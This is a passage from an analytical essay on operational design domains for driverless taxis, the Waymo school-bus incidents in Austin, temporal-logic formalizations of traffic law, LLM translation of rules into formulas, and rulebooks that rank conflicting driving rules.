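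An ODD's meaning can change when the taxonomy changes. If a new edition adds mobility scooters, an old permissive ODD will now include them, although nobody has checked the car against them. An old restrictive ODD will exclude them, so a test engineer who uses it to search a scenario database will find no scenarios with mobility scooters, even though the car will still meet them on the street. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying each ODD to one version of the taxonomy and showing the user every change of meaning when someone updates it.

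In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM wanted every attribute in the taxonomy to be either inside or outside the ODD, with nothing in between. It also accepted that no taxonomy will ever be exhaustive, so an ODD can be complete only with respect to the taxonomy it uses.

The grammar permits some lines that make no sense on a real road. Connected Places Catapult calls an ODD "reasonable" if it contains only conditions that one can predict before the car is committed to entering them. An ODD can reasonably require daylight, but not a multi-lane highway on which nobody overtakes, because another driver may overtake at any moment. Excluding cyclists may be reasonable on a private road with a gate, but not on a town street, where they may appear at any time. A manufacturer also cannot reasonably exclude children who run into the road, but it can exclude the places and hours where they are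 most likely to do so.

### Keeping a car away from a school

Here is a short ODD for an invented driverless taxi in an invented British town, in Khastgir's style:

- Anything not listed is outside the ODD.
- For zones, we allow [the mapped area Town East].
- For drivable area type, we allow [distributor roads, minor roads].
- For special structures, we allow [pedestrian crossings].
- For traffic agents, we allow [motor vehicles, vulnerable road users, animals].
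- For rainfall, we allow [less than 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute].
- For vehicle speed, we allow [up to 40 km/h].
- Exception: from [08:15 to 09:00] on [school days], we do not allow [school zones].

The last line is the kind of limit that rule 5 of the German commission called for. It needs a small, easy addition to the vocabulary, because PAS 1883:2020 defines day and night by brightness and has no attribute for the hour. A digital map format from the NDS Association, a standards body for map data, can also tie permission for automated driving to a particular road feature and to the time of day or the weekday.

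At 8:05 someone books a trip across town. The shortest route would bring the car to the school at 8:20, so the route planner picks another street. The trip takes four minutes longer, and the passenger probably doesn't notice. The exclusion has worked as intended, before the car gets near the boundary.

A second car enters the school zone at 8:12. The zone is 400 m long, which takes just over a minute at 20 km/h, so the car should be out well before 8:15. But parents have double-parked on both sides, and at 8:14 the car is still stuck behind a van. The software compares current conditions with the ODD and forecasts that the car will be outside it in one minute. Nobody on board can take over, and a slower driving mode would not help because the ODD excludes the school zone from 8:15 at any speed. The only remaining option is the minimal risk condition, so the car pulls over as far as it can,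 puts on its hazard lights and stays outside the school for the whole of arrival time.

So the car has stopped among the children it was supposed to avoid. A stopped car is dangerous mainly because it can hide people from other drivers. On January 23, 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported minor injuries. A taxi waiting with its hazard lights on would block the view just as much. The collision happened "within two blocks" of the school, so a school zone drawn tightly around the gate might not have covered the site.

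The ODD's writer could fix the line by closing the zone to new arrivals from 8:05 and letting a car already inside leave at up to 10 km/h. PAS 1883 allows this, because Khastgir lets writers add things the vehicle can do, such as changing lanes, and suggests using them to define a reduced mode. But "leave slowly" is an instruction about behavior, so the writer has had to put a conduct rule into the ODD to make the exclusion safe.

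The car checks a clock and a school calendar, but what matters is whether children are in the street. If the school opens an hour late because of snow that has since melted, the car will drive through the crowd of children at 9:10, still inside its ODD, and raise no alarm. The ODD could instead exclude any street with more than ten children within 50 m. That condition is closer to the moral concern, but the car would detect the children only when it was nearly among them, so the condition fails the test of predictability. The clock and calendar are cruder measures, but a planner can use them in advance.

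Even with a good measure, the car can leave its ODD without detecting it if the calendar fails to update or the rain sensor is faulty. Connected Places Catapult warns that the car may then behave unexpectedly, and that some risk of this will always remain for regulators to accept or reject.

### Adding an attribute for dignity

Both standards allow additions. Under ISO 34503, a new attribute must not conflict with existing ones, must be in the right group at the right level, and must have an objective measurement. Whoever adds it must justify its placement. "Time of day" easily meets these conditions.

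Suppose that the town council wants to add "respects dignity", with the Highway Code's rule against harassing pedestrians in mind. This is hard to place in the taxonomy because dignity is not a fixed object, a kind of weather or a road user. The nearest group is the one for the vehicle itself, where authors may add behaviors.

Measuring disrespect is harder. The council could ask residents what disrespect looks like from a crossing, and they might describe cars that edge forward, pass too close or sound the horn at slow walkers. An engineer could turn the first complaint into "stays at least 3 m from anyone on a crossing". This rule is useful, and perhaps most of what the residents wanted, but the attribute is now a distance. A car can keep 3 m away and still rev its motor at someone. If people later find that 3 m feels threatening in a narrow street, nothing in the ODD would give the engineer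 a reason to change the number.

Even if the council solved the measurement problem, the attribute would still be in the wrong document, because an ODD lists the conditions in which a car is meant to work. If respectful driving is one of those conditions, a car that harasses somebody has left its ODD. A tester who checks for correct operation inside the ODD could then never find a disrespectful car. The manufacturer could answer each complaint by pointing out that it had not designed the system for that situation, whereas under a conduct rule the same behavior would count as a fault.

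An ODD can still help protect people's dignity indirectly by excluding streets where cars are likely to frighten or obstruct them, as the Delft group's moral ODD would.

### Equal importance and unstated reasons

PAS 1883:2020 and ISO 34503 both treat all attributes as equally important, so a school zone counts for as much as a cobblestone surface. This is defensible because a car that cannot handle ice is unsafe on ice, however well it handles pedestrians. One excluded condition should therefore be enough to put the car outside its operational design domain.

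An ODD doesn't distinguish between ways of being outside it, which becomes a problem when a car has to leave it one way or another. Suppose our taxi is passing the edge of the school zone at 8:20 when a shower exceeds the rain limit. It can pull into the nearest lay-by, which is inside the zone, or crawl on for 300 m in rain it was not designed for. Most people would want to know how heavy the rain is and how many children are about, and would then probably choose to crawl on.

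Broad entries cause a different problem, because they can leave it unclear what the ODD includes. Under ISO 34503, listing a general attribute includes everything beneath it, and listing a zone includes everything inside that zone unless the ODD explicitly excludes it. The taxi's ODD allows the mapped area Town East. If Town East contains a shared square where children play, the rule about zones puts the square inside the ODD, but the ODD's opening line puts it outside because shared space isn't listed. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the taxi may drive there, and the author may never have thought of the square.

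Silent inclusion can also benefit people who are easy to forget. A manufacturer that has listed vulnerable road users cannot easily argue after an accident that it never mentioned horse riders. But it can make this broad commitment without testing the car near a horse, so the commitment is only as good as the tests that engineers derive from it.

The ODD also has no entry for reasons. A manufacturer might exclude a school zone because its sensors sometimes miss small children between parked cars, because parents objected, or because the council wanted the curb clear for buses. The ODD entry would be the same in each case. If the sensors later improve, an engineer who assumes they were the reason could delete the exclusion and let driverless taxis back into the zone, even if it was there because parents objected. ISO 34503 requires authors to justify an added attribute, but the justification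 concerns its position in the tree. A careful company would record the reason for an exclusion in the safety case, but the person editing the ODD would have to look for it there.

### School buses in Austin

A dispute in Austin, Texas, was over whether to change how a car behaves or where and when it may drive. Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on October 17, after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

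NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on August 20 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The rule against holding up buses had overridden the rule that protects children getting off them. Waymo corrected the software between November 5 and 17, linked 12 citations to the fault, and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It reported no collisions.

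In a letter of November 20, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had written on November 5 that updates were in place, and in one of those five a student was still in the road. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 p.m. into the evening. It wanted the restriction to last until Waymo had finished more thorough software changes. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that Waymo refused and pointed to the updates it had already made.

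In ODD terms, the district was asking for one more exception, like the last line of the taxi's ODD but for a whole city. An exception for a smaller area would hardly have worked, since school buses stop all over town. On November 24, Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator, NHTSA, whether Waymo had stopped or planned to stop driving at those hours, and whether it had a proper fix. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA also asked whether the cars' approach to school buses varied with the ODD or the location, and how an incident could lead Waymo to change an ODD.

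A narrower exclusion could cover only stopped school buses. A car that met one would then be outside its ODD and would have to stop, which is roughly what the law requires. But the car could not predict when it would meet a bus, and it might remain stopped until someone released it, long after the bus had left.

The best evidence for the district came after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car with no passengers that correctly stopped for a school bus loading students in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction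 had addressed a conflict between two software rules, but this error was human. A ban on driving during those hours would have kept the car off the street in either case.

Waymo's side can point out that only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning was Waymo's. Children at the bus stop may be no safer if human drivers carry the people who would have taken a robotaxi. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The comparison is fair but limited, because a software fault, unlike one driver's bad behavior, is present in every car that runs the release.

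By late January the Austin count had reached 23, and the Atlanta district had also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times, according to Education Week (2026). On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, and gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. The Austin figure is probably out of date, because it matches the district's letter of a year earlier. If most of the incidents came after the fix, NHTSA must be counting more than those 25.

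Waymo responds that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and not every illegal pass leads to a citation. If the record holds, the repair will have been a better permanent solution than a ban, partly because school buses also run outside the hours the district named, for sports and field trips. But nobody could know that in November 2025. There had been five new violations after an assurance that the problem was solved, so a temporary ban was the safer choice for the children. Waymo could have lifted it once the repair had a track record.

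### Who goes without a ride

The ban would have applied for more than eight hours every school day, including the hours when most people travel to work. Khastgir's introduction lists mobility for people who cannot drive among the main benefits of automated vehicles. A blind woman in Austin who takes a robotaxi to work at eight would have had to find another way to get there, though her ride endangers very few children. Her difficulty is not enough to rule out the ban, but somebody should have to weigh it.

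Exclusions by place can last much longer than exclusions by time of day, and they draw less attention. One of the sample ODDs in PAS 1883:2020 allows motorways and larger roads but not minor roads, which it describes as giving access to residential areas. Anyone living on a minor road would have to walk to the car. The Olympic Park ODD excludes potholes, which makes sense for a small vehicle on park paths. If a robotaxi company applied the same exclusion to a whole city, streets the council had neglected would lose the service too.

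The ODD shows none of this, because it describes roads and weather but not the people who live outside the boundary. A council could lay the map over census data and count how many residents over 75, or without a car, fall outside, which would take an afternoon. A council that buys the service can make the count a condition of the contract, but where a company operates on its own account, as Waymo does in Austin, someone else has to think to request it.

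## Traffic rules written in formal logic

An operational design domain (ODD) can keep a driverless taxi away from a school at 8:20, but a taxi already in the street needs an instruction such as "leave slowly". Traffic law contains many such instructions. In Germany most of them are in the Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), which is separate from the Road Traffic Act. It tells drivers to keep a sufficient distance, to overtake only at a substantially higher speed, and not to hold up traffic by driving slowly without good reason. Human drivers more or less manage with this wording, but before a computer can check a drive against these rules, somebody has to turn each sentence into a formula and each term into something a sensor can measure.

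### From a sentence of law to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues set out a four-step method for writing German motorway rules in formal logic. They first collect the statutes, court decisions and lawyers' opinions relevant to a rule. They then restate this material in plain language that is precise enough for a programmer but that a lawyer can still check. Next, they define predicates, which are statements such as "in the same lane" that are true or false of a car at a given moment. Finally, they combine the predicates into a temporal logic formula.

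The overtaking rule shows how much interpretation is needed between the legal text and the formula. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) found no definition of overtaking in the StVO, so they relied on court rulings, which count merely passing another vehicle as overtaking. To define "substantially higher" speed, they used a 2009 ruling that required trucks to be at least 10 km/h faster, and applied the same figure to cars because they found none for cars. Their rule covers any car that starts behind another, draws level on its left and ends up in front. The overtaking car must be at least 10 km/h faster until it is in front.

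The last step is to replay recorded traffic and count violations. This helped Esterle and colleagues find errors in their predicates, and they note that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean a faulty formula. Replay cannot show that a threshold is right, however, and a researcher who keeps adjusting the threshold until most drivers pass will describe how people drive instead of how they should.

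### Linear, metric and signal temporal logic

Most of these formulas use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a set time. The simplest version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if–then", so it can express the order of events. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, write the British stop-sign rule in LTL. The car must stay stopped until there is a safe gap in the traffic, and the gap must last until the car enters the junction.

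Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that LTL cannot express how long something lasts. A car that stops for a tenth of a second would satisfy an LTL rule requiring it to stop. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator, so their stop-sign rule can require the car to have stood still in front of the line for three seconds before crossing it.

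Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly with measured quantities and gives a degree of compliance as well as a verdict. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) recommend STL for requirements such as a "sufficient" distance. For example, if a car must always stay at least 3 m from anyone on a crossing, it scores +0.4 if it never comes closer than 3.4 m and −0.6 if it gets as close as 2.4 m. The score for an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment, so a car that stands 2.4 m from a pedestrian for a full minute scores the same as one that was that close for an instant, unless a second rule covers duration.

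### The safe following distance

Section 4 of the StVO requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop safely even if it suddenly brakes. Say the car in front is traveling at speed v₁ and brakes as hard as it can, at a₁. It stops after v₁²/2a₁. The car behind, with speed v₂, reaction time t and braking a₂, needs the stopping distance from the zebra crossing example. The gap has to make up the difference:

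d = v₂·t + v₂²/2a₂ − v₁²/2a₁

Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car in front can brake at 10.5 m/s² and the automated car at 10 m/s². This assumption is cautious, and it simplifies the formula because the two cars are then closest either at the start or when both have stopped, so there is no need to check the moments in between. They use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

The first two rows below use these values, and the other two change one of them.

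| Car behind | Car in front | Changed assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 120 km/h | None | 12.6 m |
| 120 km/h | 90 km/h | None | 35.8 m |
| 120 km/h | 120 km/h | Reaction time of 1 second | 36.0 m |
| 120 km/h | 120 km/h | Car behind brakes at only 7 m/s² | 36.5 m |

A gap of 12.6 m at 120 km/h may be enough for an automated car with excellent brakes on a dry road. The usual rule of thumb for German drivers, half the speedometer reading in meters, gives 60 m. The driver in front cannot know that the car behind her reacts in 0.3 seconds, and she will probably feel that it is tailgating her. The formula protects her from a collision, but a longer gap would also protect her from intimidation.

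In MTL, with slightly shortened names, the rule reads:

G( same_lane(ego, other) ∧ in_front(other, ego) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(other, ego) ∧ P ¬cut_in(other, ego) ) ⇒ safe_distance(ego, other) )

The formula requires the automated car ("ego") to keep a safe distance from any car ahead in its lane, unless that car began cutting in within the last three seconds. G means "always", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and ⇒ "if–then". O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds" and P means "a moment ago". A cut-in has just begun if the other car is cutting in now but was not a moment ago.

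Without the exception, the automated car would break the rule whenever another car squeezed in front of it. The exception reflects the sensible moral idea that you are not at fault for a danger someone else created but must correct it soon. Maierhofer and colleagues allow three seconds, which they list among their "user-defined" parameters. This is fairly generous, because if a car going 120 km/h cuts in 5 m ahead of another at the same speed, the car behind can restore the required gap in about one second by braking gently at 2 m/s².

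But the exception suspends the duty completely. An automated car that used those three seconds to speed up toward the vehicle that cut in would not violate this formula, though it might violate others. A judge would fault a human driver for doing the same.

### Rule sets tested on recorded traffic

In an early attempt in 2015, Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff formalized parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) first writes traffic rules with abstract terms and then makes each term concrete with the help of Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle can also generate the code that monitors a car. A proof checked in Isabelle can guarantee that the monitor computes the safe distance correctly, but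 not that a court would mean the same thing by "safe".

In Britain, the goal is a "digital highway code", a machine-readable version of the whole Highway Code. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) turn two junction rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. They call the work a research preview.

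| Work | Legal sources | Rules | How the authors checked them | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | StVO | Overtaking and safe distance | Proofs in Isabelle | Verified definitions and monitoring code |
| Esterle and colleagues | StVO, Vienna Convention, courts | 6 for dual carriageways | Recorded merging traffic in Germany and China | Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China |
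| Maierhofer and colleagues (motorways) | StVO, Vienna Convention, courts, lawyers | 9 | Over 2,500 vehicles, mostly on German motorways | 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, 37% obeyed all rules tested |
| Maierhofer and colleagues (intersections) | StVO, courts, legal commentary, lawyers | 5 | Over 2,000 recorded and simulated vehicles | About 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule; 18% broke the traffic-light rule in simulation |
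| Schwammberger and Alves | UK Highway Code | 3 for junctions | No traffic data | Formulas only |

The results for following distance look contradictory because the studies count different things. Esterle and colleagues report the share of time that drivers were too close, while the motorway study counts any vehicle that was too close at some point in its recording as a violator. The motorway study's perfect scores for the rules on U-turns and on leaving a lane for ambulances also mean very little, because nobody turned around and there was no traffic jam.

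Even so, only 37% of the motorway drivers obeyed every rule tested, so a car that follows the formulas strictly will drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues think this need not disrupt traffic, since automated cars react faster and can keep shorter gaps. They may be right about traffic flow, but other drivers are likely to find those short gaps threatening.

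The intersection rules define one car as endangering another if it is in the shared part of the intersection less than a second before the other arrives, enters less than half a second after the other has left, or makes a nearby driver brake by 1 m/s² or more. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 m in a second, so the rules would allow a turn that clears the shared part when an oncoming car is little more than 14 m away, as long as its driver doesn't brake that hard.

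None of the German rule sets in the table covers pedestrians or cyclists in any detail. Esterle and colleagues leave them out, and the intersection study assumes that there are no pedestrian crossings and that the car has a clear view. The omission is understandable in a first attempt, but rule 5 of the German Ethics Commission was meant above all to protect these people.

Schwammberger and Alves represent pedestrians only as "static objects", which are either present on the road or not. Their model has no sidewalks, so it cannot represent somebody walking up to the curb. Its rule for junctions makes the car give way to people crossing. In January 2022 a revision of the Highway Code extended that advice to people waiting to cross, so a digital version would need a new rule and a new predicate for people who are waiting, such as the woman at the zebra crossing.

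### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

Other engineers have started from general principles instead of individual provisions. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is intended as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the general legal duty not to harm others through carelessness. RSS turns a few maxims, such as "right of way is given, not taken," into inequalities that determine who is to blame for a collision.

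For two cars in one lane, the inequality requires a gap of at least

d = v₂·t + ½·a·t² + (v₂ + a·t)²/2b − v₁²/2a₁

Here a is the maximum acceleration of the car behind before it reacts, and b is its minimum braking afterwards. In the earlier formula, the car behind brakes as hard as it can. RSS only requires it to brake at b, so the gap has to be longer. With both cars at 120 km/h, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b at 5 m/s² and the car in front braking as hard as before, the required gap is 72 m, compared with 12.6 m under the earlier formula.

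Both distances are defensible readings of "far enough to stop". The longer one lets the car respond to an emergency ahead without creating another for its passengers or the driver behind. But under RSS, a car that keeps the required gap and brakes as specified is not to blame for any collision that follows, so whoever sets b also decides which collisions count as the car's fault.

RSS has two weaknesses as a substitute for traffic law. According to Esterle and colleagues, it checks the automated car against only one other road user at a time. According to the intersection study, it also has no basis in national law, so a car can satisfy the RSS inequalities and still pass on the wrong side.

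IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions such safety models must make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but leaves the values open. One set of values could hardly suit both icy roads in Norway and dry roads in Arizona. Unless a regulator sets them, the manufacturer will have to.

### Translation by language models

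Writing formulas by hand is slow, and the law keeps changing. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) therefore tested language models on 50 traffic rules that they had paired with MTL formulas. GPT-4 translated 73% correctly when prompted to reason step by step, and 44% when not. Most mistakes were in the logical connectives. For example, a rule for "roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or" in the formula, because no car is at both at the same time.

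The StVO allows drivers to go only so fast that they are in constant control of the vehicle. To remove the ambiguity, Manas and colleagues replaced such phrases with concrete terms before the model translated them, in this case a speed below the maximum limit. This lost some of the rule's meaning. A car doing 90 km/h on black ice where the limit is 100 km/h is not under control, but it would satisfy the new wording, so even a perfect translation of that wording would not express the original law.

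*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of translating 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a language in which programmers write facts and if–then rules. German courts had derived all 20 from a single road marking, the solid white line. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to identify who must do what, describe the scene, write the logic and explain it. This gave 15 correct translations, compared with 12 and 11 for two simpler methods, which is not a large difference in a test of 20.

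All three methods failed on the rule that a pedestrian crossing a road with a solid line may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. That may be because the rule describes what the pedestrian is entitled to expect rather than what anyone must do. It is also the only one of the 20 rules written from a pedestrian's point of view.

A car also needs to know which laws apply where it is. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched 310 Chinese legal provisions to a taxonomy of 227 traffic features, much like the taxonomies for ODDs. To help a small language model, Qwen3-8B, make the matches, they trained an extra piece of input for each feature and left the model unchanged. The model then followed step-by-step instructions to derive requirements for each situation from the matching provisions. They measured accuracy with the F1 score,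 which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and superfluous items. The matching scored 0.80, against 0.51 for the best alternative. The derived requirements scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while no alternative scored above 0.39. The requirement scores count words shared with a reference text, so a requirement with one wrong number could still score well.

In a more impressive field test, Jian and colleagues ran their monitor on 20 automated driving systems in a national competition in China, with virtual traffic added to real roads. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The researchers suspect that many systems represent pedestrians only as objects to avoid and do not record their right to go first. A monitor can therefore detect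 a great deal of bad driving even with rules that contain no difficult moral terms.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are now well behind the best models, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or". But a better translation still would not supply numbers missing from the law. In the test by Zin and colleagues, the model often translated phrases that lacked a number into a predicate like "safe distance" and left "safe" undefined, which was faithful to the law but unusable by a car.

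### The numbers behind vague words

Temporal logic is good at expressing obligations, prohibitions and duties with a deadline. "Stop at the red light", "never reverse on the motorway" and "restore the gap within three seconds" can be written as formulas with almost no loss of meaning. Temporal logic handles permissions less well because its formulas only separate drives that comply from drives that don't, so it has no operator for "may". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has such an operator, and Zin and colleagues use its categories in their Prolog rules.

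Writing traffic rules in formal logic means replacing vague words with numbers, and different studies can choose numbers that are inconsistent. The StVO lets cars in the right-hand lane pass a queue on their left at a slightly higher speed, and the motorway study takes "slightly" to mean by less than 20 km/h. Esterle and colleagues take "substantially" to mean by at least 10 km/h. By these definitions, a car going 15 km/h faster than its neighbor is both slightly and substantially faster. Each threshold is reasonable for its own rule, but a programmer combining the two rule sets would have to notice the different scales.

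Whether replacing a vague legal term with a number does harm depends on why the term was vague. Maierhofer and colleagues think traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. If so, precise rules would be an improvement for automated cars, which record detailed evidence. Zin and colleagues think drafters deliberately choose terms such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" to keep the law flexible. Each explanation seems right for some terms. A court that had exact speeds and positions could well accept a formula for following distance, but recordings would not give it a way to measure whether a driver was "considerate".

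The first section of the StVO requires constant care and mutual consideration, and forbids obstructing or bothering others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. The motorway study derives a usable rule from this section. The automated car must not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join from a ramp. This is considerate, but the rule does not require a car already in the right-hand lane to move over, slow down or make room. The formula also expresses "about to join" as "joins at some later time", which a program can check in a recording but a car on the road has to predict.

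Courtesy is difficult to check even where the law specifies it. When a lane ends, German drivers must take turns merging, each one letting one car in. Esterle and colleagues check whether the other car ended up in between, so their formula may count a driver as breaking the rule even if they left plenty of room and the other driver hesitated.

LTL, MTL and STL can't express the ban on weighing personal features, which the Ethics Commission demanded and the Road Traffic Act adopted in part, because they evaluate one drive at a time. To find out whether a car treats a child and an adult differently in an unavoidable collision, a tester has to compare two drives that are identical except for the person. Extensions of LTL exist for such comparisons, but none of the rule sets above uses them. The commission's ban on sacrificing the uninvolved looks easier to formalize, since "never steer toward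 an uninvolved person" is an ordinary prohibition, but someone would first have to define "uninvolved".

### Exceptions and legal judgment

In 2017 Henry Prakken, a specialist in law and artificial intelligence, examined Dutch traffic law with automated cars in mind. The difficulties he discussed include exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms and the need for common sense. These are old problems in programming law, and exceptions are perhaps the worst. A driver must not cross a solid white line, but everyone expects her to cross it if a child is lying in the lane or a police officer waves her across. Nobody can list every such case, and deciding whether a new one is an exception requires an idea of the rule's purpose, which the logical formula does not contain.

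One reply is that the statute lists most of the exceptions a driver meets. Esterle and colleagues add the negation of each exception to the rule's condition. For example, the StVO forbids passing on the right, except in lanes that branch off, in acceleration lanes, in dense traffic and in built-up areas away from motorways. Their formula applies the ban only if none of these exceptions holds, and it counts traffic as dense if at least eight other vehicles are within 20 m. This works well for a closed list, but each added exception makes the condition longer and harder for a lawyer to check.

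It is tidier to keep the main rule short, put the exceptions in separate layers, and tie each exception to something the sensors can detect, such as an approaching ambulance. Zin and colleagues suggest defeasible logic, in which a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. This is closer to how lawyers reason, and a programmer can add an exception without rewriting the other rules. The models in their test handled many "unless" clauses correctly but did not consistently determine which rule takes priority when rules conflict.

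These techniques let formal logic handle exceptions, but they don't replace judgment, because somebody has to recognize each exception beforehand. One of the court-made rules in the test by Zin and colleagues allows drivers to cross the solid line "only in exceptional cases". The researchers accepted two of its three translations, but a car could use them only if something else determined which cases are exceptional. Courts decide that one case at a time. Another of the 20 rules, for example, forbids drivers to cross the line to identify an offender whose offense did no harm. A programmer can add each ruling after a court makes it, but the first car in a new situation has to act before any court has ruled on it.

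German law lets that car consult a human technical supervisor if it has time to stop. In moving traffic it has to rely on an order of priority among its rules, and the law does not always provide one. For example, the StVO gives vehicles on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, but it also requires zipper merging where a lane ends and does not present this as an exception to the right-of-way rule. A merging driver may not force her way in, and courts often divide the blame after a crash. Esterle and colleagues want the regulation to clarify the point. Alves and Schwammberger doubt that any single order of priority could hold everywhere, and expect it to depend on the situation. Other engineers have tried to set out such an order in a rulebook that ranks the rules and measures how badly a car breaks each one.

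## Ranking rules that conflict

A flat list of traffic rules works as long as a car can obey all of them. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) describes a case in which a pedestrian walks into the lane and the car cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed limit all at once. If a programmer has joined the rules with "and" in a single formula, the formula is false for every trajectory still open to the car. A checker then reports a violation whether the car drives around the pedestrian or hits him. Worse, a planner that treats the rules as fixed conditions finds no trajectory for the car to follow.

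*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from real traffic. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane and nearly into oncoming traffic when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would excuse only the Waymo's swerve, because they rank a rider's life above lane discipline and lane discipline above a comfortable ride. A ranking can also be wrong, as it was in Austin, where the rule against holding up buses prevailed over the rule protecting children.

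### Scores, ranks and unranked pairs

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the format that nuTonomy, a developer of driverless cars, used for such rankings. In this format, a rule is a function r that assigns a number to each possible outcome. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everybody else in the scene. A rulebook is a finite set of rules and a ranking of them.

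The scores matter because the designers expect the car to break rules sometimes. If a speed limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment cannot improve its score by slowing down again. If the score counts the seconds above the limit instead, slowing down sooner keeps it lower. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes before impact.

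The energy score rates hitting a lighter person as less harmful. A car that hits a pedestrian at 36 km/h accelerates them to roughly its own speed, which takes about 4,000 joules for an 80 kg adult and 1,000 joules for a 20 kg child. Other things being equal, a planner that minimizes this score would steer toward the child rather than the adult. This is surely unintended, and the rule does not mention age, but it would still breach the German ban on weighing personal features. Chang and colleagues add the energy the car loses to the energy the person gains, which has the same bias. Using the square of the impact speed as the score would avoid this. Summing the energy score over all victims also offsets them against one another, so the choice of measure can settle a question that the German commission left open.

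Any two rules in a rulebook stand in one of three relations. One outranks the other, both have the same rank, or the authors have left them unranked. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

So x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When neither outcome passes this test against the other, the rulebook does not rank either above the other. Censi and colleagues prove that the ranking has no cycles, so a planner choosing from a finite set of trajectories always has at least one that no other outranks.

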